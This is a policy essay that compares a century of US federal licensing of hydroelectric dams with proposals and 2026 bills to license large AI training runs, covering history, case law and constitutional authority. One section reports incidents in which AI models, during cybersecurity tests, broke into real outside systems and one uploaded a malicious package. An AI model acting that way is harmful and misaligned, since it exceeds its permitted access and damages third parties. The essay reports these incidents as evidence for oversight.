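# Federal licensing of hydroelectric dams as a model for licensing large AI training runs

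## What the Federal Power Commission did, and what a training run is

The Federal Power Commission (FPC) was a United States agency that licensed hydroelectric dams from 1920 to 1977. A private company, city or state that wanted to build a power dam on a navigable river or federal land applied to the Commission. The Commission could refuse, or could grant a licence with conditions on how the owner built and ran the dam. Its successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), still does this work. The federal government did not need a licence for the dams it built itself.

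Some writers on AI policy want developers of the largest AI systems to need similar permission from the government before starting a training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this to the permission that US regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with dams, although dam licensing offers a century of evidence on what happens when a federal body decides, project by project, whether someone may start building. How far can that record guide the licensing of training runs?

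### Getting permission before 1920

In the late nineteenth century, alternating current let companies send electricity over long distances without losing most of it, which made waterfalls far from cities valuable. The rules for using a waterfall depended on whether it was on a navigable river or on public land.

The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 required the consent of Congress for a dam on a navigable river, plus the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Engineers. In practice a developer needed a special act of Congress for each dam. According to *The Chemehuevi Tribe of Indians et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Power Commission* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, members of Congress routinely introduced bills awarding power sites in this period, and Congress routinely passed them. The terms varied. A 1904 grant gave the developer the water power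 for 99 years in exchange for a lock and a dam, while many other grants had no end date.

Congress tried to impose some uniformity with the General Dam Act of 1906 and its 1910 amendment. The 1906 Act let the Secretary of War and the Chief of Engineers set conditions to protect navigation, and Congress kept the right to repeal a grant without compensation. The 1910 amendment capped permits at 50 years, required the two officials to consider each dam's place in a comprehensive plan for the river, and let the government revoke a permit if it paid the reasonable value of the works. Neither statute put a price on the privilege itself. Congress passed 36 special acts under the two statutes, and developers finished eight dams.

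Public land had a looser system. From 1901 the Secretary of the Interior could issue permits for power plants and lines, and could revoke them at will. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Secretary often did not issue formal permits, and companies built without them. In 1909 Interior Secretary James R. Garfield revoked forty permits in one day. Few had been revoked before, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the Federal Power Act.

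Investors disliked this because a dam costs a great deal at the start and earns the money back over decades, and a lender will hesitate if an official can end the arrangement next year. *Washington Water Power Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, a later court case, includes an example. A would-be dam builder wanted to use an 83-foot drop in a river beside the Spokane Indian Reservation. A permit under the 1901 law would have been revocable at the Secretary's discretion and would not have included the right to use the water. The builder would not invest on those terms and sought help from Congress instead. The count of eight dams from 36 acts is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since some of those projects may have failed for ordinary commercial reasons.

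Conservationists had nearly the opposite complaint. They objected that private companies were getting valuable public sites for free, often permanently, and that nobody was planning the use of each river as a whole. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Taft together vetoed five bills for private dams, and in their messages they asked for time limits and payment. The conflict peaked in 1912, when power companies sought House approval for a bill authorising seventeen major dams without charge. That effort failed because Taft vetoed a separate bill for a dam on the Coosa River.

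From then on the two sides argued mostly about the charge. The power companies held that the Constitution did not let the federal government charge for water power where it owned no surrounding land and had spent nothing on the site. The conservationists answered that Congress could attach conditions to any permission to obstruct a navigable river. They added that the government could generate and sell power at its own navigation works, so it could also license a company to do so for a fee. They also argued that steam plants cost more to run than dams, so wherever a state fixed one flat rate for electricity, dam owners would collect an excess profit that a federal charge could recover.

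### The bargain of 1920

Congress debated bills from both camps for years and passed none. The First World War made the subject more urgent, as did a feeling that the country had made poor use of its resources in preparing for it. In 1920 Congress passed a bill from the Wilson administration that covered both navigable rivers and public land, and the President signed it on 10 June.

Congress's *An Act To create a Federal Power Commission* (1920) offered developers security through licences of up to 50 years. The Commission could change a licence's terms only with the licensee's agreement and after 90 days' public notice, and a licence could end early only on grounds set out in the Act. In return, the developer accepted federal conditions, paid an annual charge, and built to plans that the Commission judged "best adapted to a comprehensive scheme" for the waterway. When the licence expired,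 the United States could take over the project by paying the owner's net investment, up to the property's fair value, plus certain damages.

Both camps could claim a victory. In *First Iowa Hydro-Electric Cooperative v. Federal Power Commission* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the Act to the conservationists' campaign for a complete national scheme, and also found in the Act's history a "vigorous determination" to develop long-idle water power. Congress wanted dams built, so a licensee had to start construction within two years, with one possible extension, or lose the licence. By contrast, people who propose approval for AI training runs mostly start from the worry that some runs should not happen, so their regulator would probably not order a company to start training by a deadline.

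The Commission began as three cabinet members, the Secretaries of War, the Interior and Agriculture, with staff borrowed from their departments. This arrangement worked badly. In 1930 Congress replaced them with five full-time commissioners, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Hydropower*). In 1935 Congress folded the 1920 Act into a broader Federal Power Act, which left the dam provisions almost unchanged and also had the Commission regulate interstate sales of electricity. In 1977 Congress abolished the FPC and transferred its functions to FERC, under the statute that created the Department of Energy (UCF Libraries' *Federal Power Commission (1920-1977)* gives the citations).

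The project in *First Iowa* is an example of what an applicant brought to the Commission. A cooperative wanted to build an earthen dam 8,300 feet long on the Cedar River in Iowa, flood 11,000 acres behind it, and send the water down an eight-mile canal to a power plant near the Mississippi. The plant would have had a capacity of 50 megawatts, and the estimated cost was $14.6 million.

### How a developer trains a model

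An AI model is physically a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a model as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, in which each weight sets the strength of one connection. At the start of training, the model's output is useless. The developer runs data through it, an algorithm measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. The finished model's abilities come from these adjustments rather than from instructions written by engineers.

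This takes AI chips, which are processors built to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Developers connect thousands of them in buildings called data centres. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Nvidia's leading model of 2022, the H100, sold for $34,000 at its release. The most powerful AI computing site in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It held an estimated $7 billion of hardware and required about 300 megawatts, six times the full capacity of the Cedar River plant. The cost and power needs of the leading sites had been roughly doubling every year, so the largest sites now are probably well beyond Colossus as it was then.

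Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product. In post-training, the developer refines it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and its weights are adjusted to favour the good ones, as judged by people or by an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

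Many companies then keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the model over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Either way, developers tend to keep fine-tuning models that are already in use, so a model's completion date is less clear than a dam's.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. One such operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For a run on identical chips the sum is simple:

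total compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100, together they reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chips would need almost five months for that. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

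A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. Several governments already use one. Thresholds are attractive for licensing because a developer can estimate a run's compute from its plans before training begins. The model's capabilities are much harder to predict, and compute is only a rough guide to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

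### Four kinds of legal control

People use the word "licensing" for several different legal arrangements, and the dam record bears on them unequally.

The lightest requirement is registration, in which a developer tells the government about a planned run and may then go ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting there and tightening the rule as AI systems become more capable. Regulators might later require a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and in time might have to approve particular runs. Dam law has a procedure that begins similarly. A developer planning a dam on certain streams outside the legal definition of navigable waters files a declaration of intention, and the Commission then investigates whether the project needs a licence.

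Training approval goes further, because the developer may not start the run until a regulator agrees. Under release approval, a developer may train any model but needs permission to deploy or publish it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an American system, uses both. The regulator first approves a plan for safe and secure training. During the run, the regulator determines what requirements the model must meet before deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets them. The regulator then decides whether the developer may deploy the model, and in what setting.

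A license could instead cover the developer, which could then start any number of runs as long as it continued to meet required standards, such as those for security and testing. Banks and airlines hold licenses of this kind.

The Commission licensed individual dam projects. It considered whether an applicant could carry out its plans, and a licensee needed written approval to transfer a licence voluntarily, but approval of one dam gave a company no right to build another. The nearest AI equivalent is therefore training approval, but a dam licence covered construction, operation and maintenance together, so it combined the equivalents of training approval and release approval in a single decision. That was reasonable for a dam because an engineer can calculate from the drawings how much land the reservoir will flood and roughly how much power the plant will produce. A regulator cannot similarly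 calculate from the plan for a training run what the model will be able to do. If Congress copied the dam licence, the regulator would have to rule on release before most of the evidence existed, which is a strong reason to prefer two decisions, as in *Certified Safe*.

A licensing regime can fail in several ways. The law may require licences for harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. The regulator may have to decide before anyone can know enough to decide well. A developer may accept conditions that are too vague to enforce, or that no longer fit the project a few years later. A violation may go unnoticed, or be discovered too late to stop. The dam licence is a good model for AI to the extent that it dealt with these problems by means that would also work for training runs.

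## Proposals to require approval for advanced AI

As of December 2026, no American statute requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing an AI model. Federal agencies review new models under a voluntary arrangement, and three states have passed laws on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Many bills in Congress would go further, some of them only days old. They differ most in when the government could intervene: before training, before the company uses the model itself, before release, or only after something has gone wrong.

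### Two early designs

The idea of licensing advanced AI became prominent in 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. In July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies proposed safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing. They also wanted a way to make developers comply, either through a supervisory authority that could punish violations or through a licence. A developer would need the licence before widely deploying a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) and potentially before developing it.

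A year later, *Certified Safe* proposed a procedure for both, with one approval for the training plan and another for deployment. The developer would consult the regulator about the run before submitting the plan, and monitoring would continue after release. Only the largest projects would go through this process. The report acknowledged difficulties, including that companies might deploy without permission, that it is hard to specify what counts as ready for release, and that experiments on models are unreliable.

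*Certified Safe* used as precedents the approval of drugs by the Food and Drug Administration and of aircraft by the Federal Aviation Administration. Drug approval comes at a later stage than dam licensing. A drug company can make a new compound in its laboratory without permission, and needs approval only to try it on people and to sell it, whereas a dam owner needs permission to build at all. Most of the bills in Congress follow the drug model.

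### Bills up to July 2026

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators introduced an early proposal, S. 5616, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. Testers would examine a model's training data and weights and deliberately attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Developers could still train any model they wanted. However, a system could not enter interstate or foreign commerce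 until it met the safety criteria, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme partly to gather evidence for a later law. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight. Officials would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2025.

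The central provision of a March 2026 bill would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). Of all the proposals in Congress, this one comes closest to regulating the kind of physical structure that a dam licence covers, but it is a ban with no approval procedure. It is also an imprecise way to limit training, because developers could keep training in existing data centres, and the ban could block a building meant only for running finished models.

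Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They reworked it into the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves the decision to train or release a model with its developer. A large developer would have to write, publish and obey a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects weights from theft, and decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer was following the framework. The developer would also publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks before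 or when deploying it, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than training runs. Private "independent verification organisations" would need a licence from the Commerce Department before they could assess the largest developers. They would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The department could also suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. This could halt a training run, but only after officials had found a reason to examine it.

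### The testing incidents and what followed

Events made this approach outdated almost at once. In July an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

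CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed that one of its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The first legislative response was a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add model-containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

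In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a check earlier in the process, with mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use a model, for instance to write the company's code, while the public has no access to it.

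Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

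Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with a bill they unveiled on 23 September, H.R. 10538 in the House, which would ban superintelligence outright. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Other advanced development would pause until a new cabinet department had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

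Accounts differ on what a developer would need once the pause ended. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit required for any work on advanced AI, with the department free to adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changes. The difference matters because a developer required only to file a plan could start training without waiting for approval. The sponsors' summary mentions review of both development and deployment, which fits either account, so it is unclear whether each training run would need its own approval.

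The pause is less ambiguous because nobody could lawfully develop advanced AI while it lasted. The bill would therefore control training from its first day, whatever rules followed. This is stricter than dam licensing has ever been, since the 1920 Act let developers apply for licenses immediately.

### The three bills of December 2026

By early December, three bills had the most detailed plans for regulating frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

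Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Under this licensing bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the checking. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

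Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and also relies on outside verifiers. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cited the summer's incidents as a reason for the bill and complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably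 dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act also covers development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, could limit how fast companies increase capabilities, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and a cap on it would restrict training runs without requiring developers to apply for permission to start them. This would be like setting a maximum height for every dam in the country instead of approving each design. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

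On their account, none of the three bills would make a developer wait for approval of a particular training run. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act mainly govern release. SAFE adds general limits on development and a check before internal use.

Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The emergency power to halt models would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would take effect after 18 months. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, the largest runs would by then use about eleven times as much compute as at enactment.

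### What is in force

Federal oversight currently rests on the executive branch. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 at the start of June 2026. It asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order therefore creates no licence, and a developer can skip the review or release a model against an agency's advice without violating the order.

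The voluntary review may be stricter in practice than on paper. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies are treating the review much like an approval, perhaps because few of them want to defy a government that is also a customer. The administration can change such an arrangement at will. Hydropower companies faced the same problem before 1920, when the Interior Secretary could revoke their permits.

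In early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. (SI stands for "superintelligence", which Trump prefers to the term "artificial intelligence".) The requirement applies to companies rather than to individual models or training runs.

The states have gone further in passing binding laws but have not moved toward licensing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

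Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Every pending bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs under a new Democratic majority.

| Scheme | What needs approval | When | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
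| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Wide deployment of a frontier model, potentially its development | Before each step | A government licensing body | Proposal only |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | The largest training runs, then deployment | Before training, and again before release | A federal regulator | Proposal only |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Models above a compute threshold | Before release | Department of Energy | Bill; would bind |
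| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Nothing in advance; officials can suspend a model | During development or deployment | Commerce Department | Bill; would bind |
| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | Public deployment; developers also file plans before development | After an initial pause on advanced AI | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Bill; would bind |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (December 2026) | No general approval; officials can block a dangerous model | When officials find a danger | New Commerce regulator | Bill; would bind |
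| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced models | Before release | New Commerce regulator | Bill; would bind |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Models must meet federal standards; limits on development possible | Before internal use or release | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft; would bind |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Nothing; developers may submit models for review | 30-day review | Federal agencies | In force; voluntary |
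| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nothing; developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Continuing | State authorities | Enacted; binding |

### Why control might have to come before training

A finished model can do damage before anyone outside the company has permission to use it, for example if someone steals it. A spy or disloyal employee who copies the weights still has the model even if a regulator later refuses to approve its release. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring good security before the training run starts, but not if it first deals with the developer at release.

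The July FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A licence requirement using that definition would not cover a model used only by its developer, even one helping to design its successor. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Requiring approval at release does little to pace that development if companies can keep improving models in private.

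The testing incidents are the best concrete evidence that harm can come before release, because the companies' own tests led to real intrusions into other people's systems. But the incidents support a narrower measure than a licence to train. In Anthropic's cases, the immediate fault was in the test set-up, and an inspector could have caught it by checking the network connections, without any say over the training run.

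The SAFE AI Act's approach has a gap. It requires evaluators to test each model before its internal deployment, but the first test can itself be dangerous, as it was when things went wrong during a test in 2026. Rules for containing a model during testing therefore have to be in place before the model exists.

A developer's promise might substitute for a legal requirement. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly committed in some form to stop, halt or pause development if a model outran their safeguards, but maintains that none has taken meaningful steps to honour that commitment. A company in a close race has an obvious reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough, while a regulator does not.

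### The case for waiting until release

The main argument for deciding at release is that a plan for a training run, unlike a plan for a dam, does not reveal what the result will be able to do. A regulator who must rule before training will either refuse many harmless runs or approve nearly everything. S. 2938 and MONITOR both place the decision at release, when there is a model to test, and neither restricts research until a company wants to release the model to the public.

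Release approval is also easier to staff, since there are fewer finished products than training runs. However, commenting on one such plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a pre-release check constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that the government could perhaps do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

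The objection about prediction is sound, but it applies only to a training approval that depends on the model's future abilities. Before training, a regulator can find out where the weights will be stored, who will have access to them, whether the test machines connect to the internet, and what result would make the developer stop. The first gate in *Certified Safe* requires roughly this kind of plan. A training approval limited to security and containment would address theft and testing accidents, and capabilities would be judged in a second decision at release. No bill in Congress clearly proposes that combination, although the Sanders-Casar bill may turn out to be close to it.

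### Objections to any licence

Some opponents reject both approval requirements, and their first objection is to the burden on companies. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that the auditing and data-sharing duties in a bipartisan bill would put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Requiring approval for training would expose more, since the application would describe a model that competitors do not yet know about.

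Delay also costs money. xAI's Colossus had an estimated $7 billion of hardware in early 2025. If that much hardware lost its value evenly over five years, three idle months would cost about $350 million. A developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work while it waited, so this figure is closer to an upper limit on the hardware loss than a forecast. Losing three months to a competitor might hurt the developer more.

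A second worry is that licences protect the companies that already have them. An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over a larger business than a newcomer can. OpenAI's early support for licensing raises the suspicion that market leaders are aware of this advantage. Careful drafting can reduce the problem. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, limits its outside assessments to "very large" developers, defined by revenue and spending on AI. But a training licence would always affect challengers as they try to catch up, because that is when their runs first become big enough to need one.

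The third objection is that any American licensing requirement would help China, which would not wait for the United States. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead and would stay there. Some heads of AI companies have taken a softer position, which also depends on what others do. The findings of S. 4214, a bill before the U.S. Congress, quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down as well. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

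Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and they can also steal weights and methods. The argument is plausible, but it does not show that the United States would keep its lead, which depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If most of it comes from Chinese laboratories' own research, an American licence would narrow the gap by roughly the length of the delay it caused. Dam licensing offers no guidance here, because delaying an American dam did not help a foreign government build one.

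## Finding the legal power to require a federal licence

Congress can require a licence only if the Constitution gives it power over the activity. For dams, that power comes from two clauses. The Commerce Clause covers trade among the states and with foreign countries, and courts have long held that this includes control of navigable rivers. The Property Clause covers land that the United States owns. A dam licence therefore gave the developer the privilege of using a public river or public land, and the government could charge for that privilege and attach conditions to it.

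In a 1940 case about the New River, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that because Congress could refuse to let anyone obstruct navigable waters, it could also "grant the privilege on terms". The Court repeated this argument in *First Iowa*.

### Private chips in a private building

A training run takes place in a private building, on chips the developer owns or rents. It obstructs no river and usually occupies no public land, so it is hard to say what public resource the government would be lending.

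The Supreme Court has resisted treating ordinary business as a privilege. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had to give up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest across state lines. The Court ruled that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, so the government had to pay for what it took. Judges would probably not consider training a model a special government benefit either.

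This limits what an AI licence could contain. Congress could still set safety conditions and charge fees to cover the regulator's costs. But a clause like the 1920 Act's, which lets the government take over a project by paying the owner's net investment, would probably violate the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation if Congress applied it to a model's weights, because the weights might be worth many times what the developer spent.

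The licence requirement itself has a stronger legal basis, because the Commerce Clause does not depend on public property. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, since home growing as a whole could affect the national market. A large training run has much clearer links to interstate trade. The developer buys chips from other states and countries, collects data over the internet, and usually plans to sell access to the model nationwide.

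An opponent could cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on having guns near schools because gun possession is not an economic activity. A developer might argue similarly that an internal research model never enters the market, but that argument would be weak coming from a company running tens of thousands of chips.

Federal jurisdiction over dams has also expanded beyond public property. The Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Federal Power Act* lists four grounds for it. Three involve federal land, navigable streams or surplus water from a federal dam. The fourth covers dams built since August 1935 on non-navigable streams if they affect interstate commerce, for instance by supplying an interstate power grid. The fourth ground is the best precedent for an AI licence because it rests on a project's effect on commerce rather than on its use of a public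 resource.

### Data centres on federal land

Federal sites are a partial exception. The Department of Energy has invited companies to build AI data centres at some of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. As landlord, the government could use the lease to require approval before any training run above a certain size starts.

In *Federal Power Commission v. Oregon* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Property Clause, which gives Congress power over federal property, was enough to support the licence for the Pelton Project, a 205-foot dam on the Deschutes River. Everyone involved treated the river as non-navigable, but both ends of the dam would stand on land that the United States had reserved.

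But a dam has to be built on a river, while a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. A company that disliked the terms of a federal lease could use a private site instead. Leases would be a reasonable way to try out an approval procedure, but they could not support a national requirement.

### Federal licences and state permits

Even where Congress has the power to require a licence, it must decide whether a state can still block the project. In *First Iowa*, state law required a permit from Iowa's Executive Council, which could approve a diversion only if the water returned to the stream at the nearest practicable place. The cooperative instead planned a canal that would carry nearly all of the Cedar River's water to the Mississippi, a change that more than quadrupled the plant's planned yearly output. Obeying Iowa's rule would have meant returning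 to a smaller design that the Commission had already judged inadequate.

The Commission dismissed the application because the cooperative had not shown that it complied with Iowa's permit law. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1946. It reasoned that a compulsory state permit would give Iowa a veto over a federal project, and that two agencies could not sensibly both have the final word on the same question. It also noted that a 1917 bill would have required state consent, but Congress never enacted that requirement.

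Section 27 of the Federal Power Act gave Iowa's side some support. It preserves state laws on water used "in irrigation or for municipal or other uses", and "other uses", read broadly, might include power dams. The Court limited the phrase to uses similar to irrigation and city water supply, so section 27 protected rights to water but not a state's power to refuse a dam.

Oregon also lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1955. Its Fish Commission had refused a permit for the Pelton Project, which would cut salmon and steelhead off from their spawning grounds. The developer agreed to build fish facilities and a second dam to even out the river's flow, at an estimated cost of $4.43 million. The Court held that the project did not need Oregon's consent and that the Federal Power Commission had acted reasonably in accepting the fish plan.

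In *California v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1990), California wanted more water left in Rock Creek than FERC's licence required. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with FERC and kept its own earlier reading of section 27 of the Federal Power Act.

### How states regained a veto

By then Congress had given states another way to intervene. Under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act of 1972, anyone who seeks a federal licence for an activity that may discharge into navigable waters must get the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality requirements. The state can attach conditions, which become part of the federal licence. If the state refuses to certify the project, the federal agency cannot issue the licence, according to *Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026), a tracker from Harvard's environmental law programme.

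The Supreme Court read this power broadly in *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994). A city and a local utility wanted to divert about three quarters of the Dosewallips River around a 1.2-mile stretch, leaving 65 to 155 cubic feet per second, depending on the season. Washington State required 100 to 200 to protect salmon and steelhead. The developers argued that section 401 let the state regulate only the project's discharges, and only water quality, not quantity. The Court ruled against them 7–2, holding that once a project involves a discharge, the state can set conditions on the whole activity, and that taking too much water from a river can destroy it as a fishery.

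Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote both this opinion and the 1990 one, which had rejected California's flow requirement. The two decisions are compatible because California had relied on its own law, whereas Washington used a power that Congress had given it. *Sleeping Giant Awakens*, a law-journal article, nevertheless argued that the second decision "laid waste" to the first. *State Control of Hydropower Development* (1994) argued that Congress had never intended section 401 to cover minimum flows.

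The extent of that power is still disputed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) narrowed it by rule in 2020, a court threw out the rule in 2021, the Supreme Court reinstated it in 2022, and a new rule widened state review again in 2023. On 2 December 2026, EPA (2026) announced that it was narrowing the power again. States may now consider only whether a project's discharges meet water-quality requirements, and they can no longer reset the one-year deadline by asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. SEJ's *E.P.A. Limits States’ Ability to Block Pipelines* (2026) lists hydroelectric dams among the projects covered.

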